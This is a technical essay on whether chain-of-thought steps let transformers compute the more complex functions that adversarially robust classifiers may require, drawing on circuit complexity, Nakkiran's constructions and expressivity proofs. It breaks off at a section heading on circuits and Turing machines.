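# Chain-of-thought expressivity and the complexity of robust classifiers

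## Robust classification, circuit classes and the question

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Many accurate classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels them. A robust classifier gives the right label on an input and on every allowed alteration of it. Some theorists argue that such a classifier has to compute a more complex function than one that is only accurate. Theorems from a separate line of work suggest that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can compute more when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

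Research on chain-of-thought expressivity and research on the complexity of robust classifiers have developed separately, and there appears to be no published theorem connecting them. Whether chain-of-thought steps can provide the complexity that robustness requires depends on what "complexity" means, and the word has several easily confused meanings.

### Standard loss and adversarial loss

Let $D$ be a distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, and let $f$ be the classifier's decision function, the map from inputs to labels that it computes. The standard loss of $f$ is the probability of a wrong label on a random input:

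$$\text{StdLoss}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

Adversarial loss needs two more ingredients: a distance $d$ between inputs, and a perturbation radius $r$, which limits how far the adversary may move an input. The adversary knows both $f$ and $x$ and picks the worst input within reach. In the form that Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, uses, the loss is the average of a maximum:

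$$\text{AdvLoss}_r(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le r} \mathbb{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the probability that a random input has at least one allowed perturbation that the classifier misclassifies. Nakkiran measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, which suits the pixels of an image. For text, a natural distance is the number of changed tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input.

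Suppose a spam filter labels 97 of 100 emails correctly, so its standard loss is 0.03. If an adversary who may change one word in each email can make the filter mislabel 40 of those 97, the filter's adversarial loss is 0.43.

The three original mistakes still count because the adversary may also leave an email unchanged, so adversarial loss can never be lower than standard loss. It can be much higher than the loss under random noise. If each of the 40 vulnerable emails has a thousand possible one-word changes and only one fools the classifier, a random change will almost never be the right one, but an adversary will always find it. Nakkiran's note starts from this gap, since the methods of 2019 produced classifiers that handled random noise well but adversarial changes badly.

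No robust classifier exists if the radius is too large. For example, if two emails with different correct labels differ in only two words, then changing one word in each can produce the same text, and no classifier can give that text both labels. Nakkiran sets this case aside for images, arguing that people seem to classify them robustly, so some robust classifier must be possible.

### What "complexity" can mean for a classifier

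Nakkiran's note uses the word in two senses. Its main hypothesis glosses complexity as capacity, roughly the richness of the family of functions from which training picks one, while its most extreme example measures complexity by running time. At least five measures are in play in the wider literature:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in which a network stores what it has learned;
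- circuit size, the number of elementary operations that the computation takes;
- circuit depth, the length of the longest run of operations in which each has to wait for the one before; for a model that writes a chain of thought, the number of serial steps plays a similar part;
- running time, the total work on an ordinary sequential computer;
- the geometry of the decision boundary, meaning how often and how abruptly the label changes as the input moves.

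Size and running time mostly rise together, but the other measures can differ widely. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, can be computed for $n$ bits by a circuit of $n-1$ two-input gates, which is about as small as a circuit can be for a function that depends on all its inputs. Yet flipping any bit of any input flips the answer, so parity's boundary is as intricate as a boundary on bit strings can be, and robust classification is impossible even at a radius of one bit. A classifier for a list of a million randomly labeled names needs a great deal of storage but hardly any depth, since it can compare the input with every name at once. Multiplying a long list of permutations, by contrast, requires only one small multiplication table, but the computation has to use it many times, and nobody has found a way to compress the work into a fixed number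 of parallel rounds.

The answer therefore depends on the measure of complexity. A transformer applies the same weights at every step of its chain of thought, so a longer chain adds depth and running time but no parameters. A longer chain could be the right remedy if robustness needs more depth, but it looks like the wrong one if robustness needs more parameters.

### Circuits and the ladder of classes

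Complexity theorists define "depth" precisely using Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes bits as input. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and one gate produces the output. Size is the number of gates, depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and fan-in is the maximum number of wires entering a gate. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$, and a simple rule that generates them. All four classes below limit circuit size to a polynomial in $n$.

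| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | NOT; AND and OR with any number of inputs | Does the string contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC0 | constant | the same, and majority gates | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | proportional to $\log n$ | NOT; AND and OR with two inputs | What is the product of this list of permutations of five objects? |
| P | up to polynomial | any of these | Given the wiring of a circuit and its input bits, what is its output? |

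A logarithmic-depth circuit can solve the permutation product problem by multiplying neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, so that a thousand permutations take ten rounds. A constant-depth circuit has the same number of rounds for a thousand permutations as for a billion. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also complete for NC1, which means that every problem in NC1 reduces to it, so a TC0 circuit family for it would make the two classes equal. The problem in the last row is likewise complete for P. The obvious way to solve it is to evaluate the gates one after another, and no one has found a fundamentally more parallel method.

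Each class contains the one above it in the table. NC1 contains TC0 even though it has no majority gates, because a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can count the 1s and so compute majority. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, reports which classes are known to be strictly larger than the last. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because no AC0 family computes majority. The survey gives no such proof for the larger classes, and it lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question. It does not discuss NC1, but whether TC0 equals NC1 must also be open, since a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also show that it is smaller than P.

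Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ but have long been unable to prove it. In *Ryan Williams strikes again*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes the general programme of separating classes as largely a failure except for low-level circuit classes. This is partly because of the natural proofs barrier of Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the barrier rules out using the style of argument that worked against weaker circuits on TC0.

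AI systems settled many open problems in this field in the autumn of 2026, but TC0, NC1 and P have still not been separated. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results that OpenAI released on October 6, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, and none of them separates these classes. One of the most important, L = BPL, instead proves two classes equal, by showing that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noted that the release also lacked a proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result closest to a breakthrough was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on November 23. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*,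 a collection of posts that runs to December 3, explains that the theorem does not carry over to Boolean circuits and supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Events of the same autumn are a reason to be a little less confident in these separations. Theorists also widely believed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, and OpenAI refuted it in October. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering a personal estimate that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that refutation and raising it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP, which seems about the right size of adjustment. The refuted hypothesis was about the precise speed of algorithms. It would be much more surprising if TC0 equaled NC1, because a fixed number of parallel rounds could then replace a number that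 grows with the input.

A TC0 classifier could also have tiny loss on a function that lies outside TC0. Every TC0 family gets such a function wrong on some inputs, but those inputs might be very rare, and both losses are averages over $D$. An argument from circuit classes to adversarial loss therefore needs a function that is average-case hard, meaning that no algorithm in the class predicts it noticeably better than chance on random inputs.

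### How a transformer reaches an answer

A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention replaces the vector at each position $i$ with a weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ carries information from position $j$ and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well the contents of the two positions match. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its output from the final vector. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's description, a yes-or-no classifier converts this vector into a probability and outputs yes if the probability is at least one half.

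A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, and its number of layers does not depend on the length of the input. A model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. In this respect it resembles a constant-depth circuit, and theorists have proved that, with numbers of realistic precision, such a model can compute only functions in TC0 when it answers without a chain of thought.

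With a chain of thought the model does not answer straight away. It produces one token, appends it to the input, and runs again on the longer text. Kolaitis and Sengupta write this as a recursion. If $F(w)$ is the token that the model produces on text $w$, then

$$F^0(w) = w, \qquad F^i(w) = F^{i-1}(w) \cdot F\big(F^{i-1}(w)\big),$$

where the dot joins two strings end to end. Every new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the rounds add up: a thousand intermediate tokens from the 100-layer model can string together as many as 100,000 rounds. The link between one run and the next is narrow, because each run passes on only a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary. It is wide enough, however, for a model with polynomially many steps to solve problems throughout P.

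These expressivity results show that some setting of the weights computes a function, but they do not address whether training would find that setting.

### Three hypotheses about robust classifiers

Why, if robust classifiers exist, are they so hard to obtain? Nakkiran separates three hypotheses.

- (A) Learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one.
- (B) Learning a robust classifier takes more computation, even when the examples suffice in principle.
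- (C) The robust classifier is itself more complex than an accurate one.

Hypotheses (A) and (B) concern the difficulty of learning, while (C) concerns only the finished classifier. If no function in the family being searched is robust, neither more data nor better training within that family will help. Nakkiran allows that the hypotheses overlap. The usual training method might fail to reach robust networks because it is a weak learner, or because the networks it tends to find are too simple, and these two explanations are hard to distinguish in practice. Nakkiran proves that (C) holds for certain artificial tasks. This shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but not how far it applies to images or language.

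Suppose (C) does hold for some task. Can serial steps supply the missing complexity?

The circuit theorems bear on that question only if the task meets three conditions. First, a classifier that answers without a chain of thought must be able to reach low standard loss, or there would be no contrast between accuracy and robustness. Second, low adversarial loss must require a function that is outside TC0 and hard on average, or a chain of thought would be unnecessary. Third, the function must be in P, because a chain with a polynomial number of steps can't compute anything outside it. A task whose robust solution takes exponential time, like the most extreme of Nakkiran's examples, is out of reach with or without a chain of thought. Even when a task meets all three conditions, a suitable setting of the weights is only a possibility. Training still has to find it, which brings back (A) and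 (B), and the chain has to be correct on every input the adversary can reach, even though one wrong intermediate token may spoil all the steps after it.

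## Why a robust classifier may have to compute more

An early argument for hypothesis (C), that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an accurate one, is geometric. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) drew points from two classes that a straight line separates. Around each point they drew a square containing every input the adversary can change it to. The line classifies every point correctly, but it cuts through some of the squares, so it misclassifies some perturbed inputs. A boundary that doesn't cross any square has to curve around them, and they argued that this takes a classifier with more capacity.

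### Capacity in adversarial training

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests whether robust classifiers need larger networks. It uses adversarial training, which perturbs each training example before the network learns from it. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps in the direction that most raises the network's error, and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the permitted radius. The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size. After adversarial training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. The best larger network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried.

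On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a simple network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives these results:

| Training | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Final training loss |
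|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | simple | 92.7% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Adversarial | simple | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Adversarial | wide | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.022 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss on the training images, which were perturbed in adversarial training. A loss of 1.11 means the network typically gave the right label a probability of about 33%, and a loss of 0.022 means about 98%. So the simple network could not fit the perturbed training images and the wide one could, as hypothesis (C) predicts. But on new images, the wide network's accuracy under attack was only 2.1 points higher than the simple network's. Its remaining problem was generalizing from the training set, which looks more like hypothesis (A), a shortage of examples.

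Later studies of scale have not separated the effect of model size from that of data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and found that the best accuracy under attack grew as training computation to the power 0.01. This means that ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, and raising accuracy by a tenth of its value takes about 14,000 times the computation. Model size mattered more once they added synthetic training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that, for networks whose output can never change by more than their input, extra data helps less and less unless the model grows too.

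Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put both factors into one formula. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images of ideal quality, they fitted the loss as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Capacity and data each reduce their own term, and neither touches $E$. Their best network reached 73.71% under attack, a record at the time. A smaller one, with 79 million parameters, beat the previous record-holder's 267 million by about one point on the same training budget, so that earlier model had not been short of parameters.

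The formula also predicts a ceiling near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. With the help of three people and GPT-4, they classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the picture ambiguous or turned it into a picture of something else. So no classifier, however complex, could eliminate all of the remaining loss at this radius. Eliminating the rest would take a lot of computation, and they estimate that matching human performance by scale alone would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

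Transformers that classify text show a similar mixture. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned language models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters and attacked them by appending ten tokens to each text. Without adversarial training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. The attack fooled the smallest model on nearly all movie reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Even the smallest model was 98% accurate on clean spam data. With adversarial training, the larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also describes larger models needing fewer examples, in a synthetic setting where the extra data needed for robustness grows with the square of the radius,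 but more slowly for larger models. If capacity lowers the number of examples needed, we can't tell from an improvement with size whether (A) or (C) was the obstacle.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much steadier trend for image models, in which attack success falls by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. But this figure is an average over random perturbations, masks and standard sets of altered images, so it is closer to loss under noise than to adversarial loss.

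None of these experiments isolates depth. Mądry and colleagues widened the layers of their CIFAR-10 network, which adds parameters but no rounds of computation. To show that robustness can require a particular kind of complexity, one needs a task simple enough to allow proofs.

### A task that rounding repairs

Nakkiran's Construction 1 is such a task. A fair coin picks the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the input's $n$ coordinates then independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

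A linear classifier with equal weights takes a majority vote. For $n = 90{,}000$, the 0.51 to 0.49 advantage gives the correct side an average lead of $0.02n = 1{,}800$, with a standard deviation of about 300. The vote is wrong only if the lead falls six standard deviations below its average, which happens on about one in a billion inputs. Random noise of up to ½ on every coordinate changes little because the errors mostly cancel, and the standard deviation rises only from 300 to 312.

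An adversary who is allowed to move every coordinate by ½ can push them all against the correct label. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the total shifts by 45,000, far more than the lead of 1,800.

Changing the weights does not help, because for any weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the average lead is at most $0.02\sum_i |w_i|$, while an adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can shift the total by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. At any radius above 0.02, this shift exceeds the average lead of every linear classifier. A classifier that relies on very few coordinates can still withstand the attack by chance, so the proof guarantees only a constant adversarial loss for all linear classifiers, about 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 1/2$.

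Relying on few coordinates has a price. A classifier that looks at a single coordinate is immune to the attack, since moving $+1$ by ½ leaves it positive, but it is wrong 49% of the time. To bring the standard loss down to 1%, a vote needs about 13,500 coordinates. Its average lead is then 270, and the adversary can shift the total by 6,750. For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves the trade-off

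$$\text{AdvLoss}_\varepsilon(f) + \text{StdLoss}(f)^{\gamma} \ge 1,$$

with a constant $\gamma > 0$ that depends only on $\varepsilon$. As the standard loss approaches 0, the adversarial loss has to approach 1. The trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers and not from the task. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, whichever is nearer, it undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, and its adversarial loss drops to the same one in a billion as its standard loss.

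So hypothesis (C) holds here, but the additional complexity is slight. A circuit can round all the coordinates in parallel and then take one majority. These two rounds of work are well within TC0, so serial steps would not help. Nakkiran acknowledges that the example may be unsatisfying for this reason, and asks whether cleaning the input in a way that takes little computation can always turn an accurate classifier into a robust one.

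### A fragile feature beside a hard function

Construction 2 answers no. It starts from a function $g$ that maps $n$ bits to one bit and is average-case hard for every algorithm within a given time limit. For a random string $z$, the input and the label are

$$x = (\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z), \qquad y = g(z).$$

The first coordinate is a fragile feature. It is 0 when the label is 0 and $\varepsilon$ when the label is 1, so a classifier that reads only this coordinate has a standard loss of zero. An adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can always set it to 0. The string $z$ still determines the label, but only through $g$.

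The proof turns any robust classifier $f$ into a predictor for $g$. Given a random $z$, put a 0 in front of it and run $f$ on the result. The input $(0, z)$ lies within the adversary's reach whether $g(z)$ is 0 or 1, so whenever $f$ withstands all perturbations of $x$, its output on $(0, z)$ has to be $g(z)$. Hence

$$\Pr_z\big[f(0,z) = g(z)\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \text{AdvLoss}_\varepsilon(f).$$

If $f$ runs within the time limit, the left side can exceed ½ by only a small amount, so the adversarial loss can be only slightly below ½. If $\varepsilon$ is below ½, a slower classifier can be perfectly robust by rounding the remaining coordinates to recover $z$ and then computing $g(z)$.

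Nakkiran suggests a random function for $g$. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions from $n$ bits to one bit, far more than there are small circuits, so for most of them no small circuit does appreciably better than guessing. This choice makes robust classification exponentially harder than accurate classification, because a robust classifier then amounts to an enormous lookup table.

The formal version of the construction avoids making the fragile feature a single, conspicuous coordinate with a smaller scale than the others. Each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the information is in the differences between paired coordinates, with numbers wrapping round from 1 to 0. In one group of pairs, the difference is $2\varepsilon$ or 0 depending on the label, and the adversary can erase it by moving the two members of each pair towards each other by $\varepsilon$ each. In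 the other group, the difference is ½ or 0 depending on a bit of $z$. Moving both members by $\varepsilon$ changes that difference by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is too little to confuse the two cases if $\varepsilon$ is below ⅛. Repeating the label in many pairs also lets the simple classifier withstand random noise, as real image classifiers do.

### Error-correcting codes

Construction 2 fails when distance is the number of changed symbols, as it usually is for text. An adversary allowed to flip a few bits can erase the feature and also alter $z$, turning inputs with different labels into the same string.

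Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, close this gap with an error-correcting code, a way of rewriting a message with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it after damage. Their code turns $n+1$ bits into $m$ bits, where $m$ is a constant multiple of $n$, and the decoder recovers the message exactly even if an adversary has chosen and flipped up to $m/8$ of them. The task is to tell apart two kinds of input, each built from a random string $z$:

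$$D_0:\ \big(0,\ \text{Encode}(z,\ g(z))\big), \qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\ \text{Encode}(z,\ 1-g(z))\big).$$

The first bit is the label. The encoded message contains $z$ and one more bit, which equals $g(z)$ in $D_0$ and differs from it in $D_1$.

1. *An accurate classifier is trivial.* It outputs the leading bit and is never wrong on clean inputs.
2. *A robust classifier exists.* It ignores the leading bit, decodes the rest to obtain $z$ and the extra bit $c$, computes $g(z)$, and outputs 0 if $c = g(z)$ and 1 otherwise. No set of $m/8$ flips can mislead it.
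3. *No efficient classifier is robust.* Let the adversary always set the leading bit to 0, and suppose that some efficient classifier $R$ still beats chance. Then $R$ yields an efficient predictor for $g$. Given $z$, guess a random bit $c$, encode $(z, c)$, put a 0 in front and run $R$. If $R$ outputs 0, predict that $g(z) = c$, and if it outputs 1, predict the opposite. The prediction is right exactly when $R$ is, which contradicts the average-case hardness of $g$.

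The redundancy lets the robust classifier tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the input, while a single attack that changes at most one bit defeats every efficient classifier. Adversarial loss can count perturbations that no realistic adversary could find, but that is not a concern here because this attack takes no computation.

When $g$ is hard for every efficient algorithm, creating the data is also a problem, because whoever labels the examples has to know $g(z)$. Degwekar and colleagues solve this with a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute but hard to undo. The data's creator picks a string $u$, encodes its scrambled version, and uses as the secret a bit that is easy to compute from $u$ but hard to predict from the scrambled version. Unlike the first version, this construction relies on a cryptographic assumption.

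### Five worlds and a smaller gap

The same paper places its result within a set of five "worlds" that two earlier papers by Sébastien Bubeck and coauthors introduced. Each world is a possible explanation for why a task that is easy to classify accurately might be hard to classify robustly. Three of them correspond to hypotheses (A), (B) and (C).

| World | Robust classifiers | Obstacle | Hypothesis |
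|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none exist | the task itself | – |
| 2 | exist, but none is efficient | computing the label | (C) |
| 3 | efficient ones exist | number of training examples | (A) |
| 4 | efficient ones exist and few examples suffice | computation during training | (B) |
| 5 | efficient ones exist and are efficient to learn | perhaps only that nobody has found the right algorithm | – |

The construction above belongs to World 2. The paper also builds tasks for World 4, where the robust classifier is efficient but hard to learn.

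Degwekar and colleagues warn that the map is coarse, because it counts any polynomial-time computation as efficient. A function in P but outside TC0 is efficient by this standard, so a task built on it would not belong to World 2. Yet a chain of thought might let a model compute such a function when it otherwise could not.

The proof does not depend on a particular definition of efficiency. Degwekar and colleagues remark that the result "scales down" to finer notions of efficiency, because $g$ only has to be average-case hard for the weaker class of classifiers and computable by the stronger one. Nakkiran similarly suggests that $g$ could be hard only for neural networks of some bounded size.

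Applying the remark to TC0 and P requires some checks that the paper doesn't make. The third step of the proof builds a predictor that encodes a message before it runs $R$, so TC0, the weaker class, must be able to do the encoding. It can for the common codes in which every output bit is the parity of a fixed set of message bits, because majority gates can compute parity in constant depth. P, the stronger class, must be able to decode the message and compute $g$, and both are possible in polynomial time. Labeling the data is no longer difficult, because its creator can compute $g$ directly. The argument still needs a $g$ in P that is average-case hard for TC0. Proving that one exists would separate the two classes, so any version for transformers has to assume it.

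### Planted features and natural ones

Hypothesis (C) may not be true of photographs or emails. Nakkiran says that a distribution built on an exponentially hard function is unlikely to appear in nature.

Without the planted leading bit, an accurate classifier would also have to compute $g$, so accuracy would be as hard as robustness. Robustness is harder than accuracy only when the label can be computed from the input in two ways, one easy but fragile and the other hard but robust. A defender of (C) therefore has to show that both ways exist for a natural task.

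There is decent evidence for the easy route. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the simple network with ordinary training correctly labeled 92.7% of new photographs, but only 0.8% after tiny changes of up to 8 levels in 255. The network was using features that predicted the label on new images but became unreliable after these changes. Adversarial training, which should discourage a network from using such features, cut accuracy on clean images by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. We would expect this if both networks had given up useful features and the wide one had found more to replace them.

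Other explanations fit some of the same facts. The attack might work by adding patterns that never occur in real photographs, without removing anything that helps predict the label. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the lost accuracy to the fact that adversarial training, which keeps a network from memorizing mislabeled images, also keeps it from memorizing correctly labeled but unusual ones.

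Sanyal and colleagues also question the drawing that began the argument. A simplified version of their example uses points with whole-number coordinates in the plane. One class consists of points such as $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and the other of points such as $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. A diagonal line separates them, but no line can stay more than about 0.35 away from all the points. A classifier that rounds an input to the nearest whole-number point and checks whether the coordinates add up to an even number tolerates any movement shorter than 0.5. Its boundary is a checkerboard, which looks far more complicated than a line. Yet the family of robust classifiers in their theorem is slightly simpler than the family of lines when measured by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They conclude that an intricate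 boundary may only reflect a poor representation of the input. The adversarial loss they prove for lines is only 0.0005, but that doesn't undermine the conceptual point that a boundary that bends more doesn't have to take more computation.

Experiments that vary the labels instead of the network are also inconclusive. Sanyal and colleagues found that training on finer categories, such as breeds instead of "dog", made classifiers more robust. But *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports that robust accuracy on a two-class task fell as the number of training classes rose. "Complexity" in that comparison means the number of output classes, which has no fixed relation to depth or running time.

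The evidence for the hard route is weakest. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer had become a set of thresholds that ignore small changes to dark pixels, a shallow computation that closely resembles the rounding in Construction 1. Thresholds alone did not make a network robust, since one that the researchers gave such features by hand, without adversarial training, failed on every attacked test image. Still, nothing they found inside the robust network looks like a long serial computation.

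Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gamaleldin Elsayed and others in which images crafted against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. This is what one would expect if classifying images robustly takes longer. But people who had more time may have used it to look again rather than to reason for longer, and images crafted against robust networks can fool people even when they take as long as they like.

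## What serial steps add to a transformer

The tasks that Degwekar and colleagues constructed require a chain of thought only if a transformer that answers immediately cannot compute their hard function $g$. Theorists have found the limits of such transformers by translating them into circuits, and have measured what a chain of thought adds by translating circuits and other machines into transformers.

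### Why a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0

The first translation, as Kolaitis and Sengupta outline it, builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connects these circuits in the order the layers run. It assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that on an input of $n$ tokens, the model stores every number in at most $c \log n$ bits, for some constant $c$.

1. *Operations on a few numbers.* Multiplying two stored numbers takes only a few times $\log n$ bits as input. Bit strings of that length have only polynomially many possible values, so a circuit can contain the whole table of answers and look up the right one in constant depth.
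2. *Averages.* Attention adds up numbers from all $n$ positions. AND and OR gates cannot count that many terms in constant depth, but majority gates can. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate tests whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1, and $n$ such gates side by side, one for each $k$, give the exact count.
3. *Layers.* If each layer becomes a circuit of depth 20, then 100 layers become a circuit of depth 2,000, whatever the length of the input.

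The whole transformer is therefore a TC0 circuit. This holds for softmax attention, which real models use and which gives every position some weight. It also holds for averaging hard attention, an idealized version that divides the weight equally among the best-matching positions. If attention picks a single best match, there is nothing to average, and the transformer is only an AC0 circuit.

Precision matters because a model needs about $\log n$ bits to represent a position or a weight of $1/n$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the 16-bit format BF16 has no value between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. They prove that a transformer with any constant number of bits of precision and no chain of thought can compute only functions in AC0, so it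 cannot decide parity on long inputs.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the older proofs for logarithmic precision, which assumed that a model adds up all the terms exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Li and colleagues proved the TC0 bound with this kind of rounding for fixed-point numbers. They left the question open for floating-point numbers of growing precision.

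The bound is also tight if the embedding size (the length of the vector at each position) can grow polynomially with $n$, because log-precision transformers can then compute everything in TC0.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, some ordinary mathematics lies outside TC0. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets, and solving a system of linear equations. Both use arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token. Under the same assumption, they proved that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an input length at which no transformer within those limits can solve the task. Neither task takes much total work, but they point out that the work does not divide into a fixed number of parallel rounds.

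### Writing down a running product

The permutation product problem shows most simply how a chain gets around this limit. Write a permutation of five objects as a row of five digits. To multiply a running product by the next permutation, read the new row as a list of places: 23451 means "take the entry in place 2, then the one in place 3", and so on. For the list 21345, 23451, 32154, 51234, a model with a chain of thought would write one token at each step:

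| Step | Permutation it reads | Product it reads back | Product it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21345 | – | 21345 |
| 2 | 23451 | 21345 | 13452 |
| 3 | 32154 | 13452 | 43125 |
| 4 | 51234 | 43125 | 54312 |

At each step, attention fetches one permutation from the input, and the small network in a later layer looks up its product with the running result. The last token is the answer. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the model needs a vocabulary of 120 symbols and a multiplication table with 14,400 entries, regardless of the list's length.

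Without the written products, the transformer would have to combine all the permutations within a fixed number of layers. This is possible for addition modulo 7, because order doesn't matter and attention can count how often each number occurs. Order does matter for permutations, but with up to four objects, the products still have enough structure for a constant-depth circuit to break them into counting problems. With five or more objects, that structure is missing, and the problem is complete for NC1 by Barrington's theorem.

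Fetching the right permutation takes some care, because attention matches contents and not places. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this by letting the model compute its position. Suppose a token attends equally to everything before it, and only the start symbol has the value 1 while all others have 0. The average for the $i$th token is then $1/i$. A similar average over the chain alone shows how many steps the model has taken. To compare two such counts, they use layer normalization, the routine rescaling of vectors inside a transformer, to turn a pair of numbers into

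$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+y^2)}}.$$

This vector depends only on the ratio of $x$ to $y$, so the different denominators cancel. If $\phi_q$ stands for $\phi(q, 1)$, the match between counts $q$ and $k$ is

$$\phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 when $q = k$ and is smaller otherwise. Hard attention therefore goes to exactly the right place. The margin is thin, though. For $q = 1{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}001$, the match falls short of 1 by about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. Logarithmically many bits can register such a difference, but a 16-bit format can't.

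The same construction works for any finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that reads a string once from left to right and updates its state at each symbol. The problems these devices can solve are called regular languages. For a list of permutations, the state is the running product, and the task is to decide whether the final product leaves all the objects in place. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can recognize any regular language in $n+1$ steps by writing the state after each of the $n$ input symbols and then the answer. They assume averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and a slightly generalized layer normalization that can rescale a chosen part of a vector. The embedding size is fixed.

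### From running products to circuits and Turing machines

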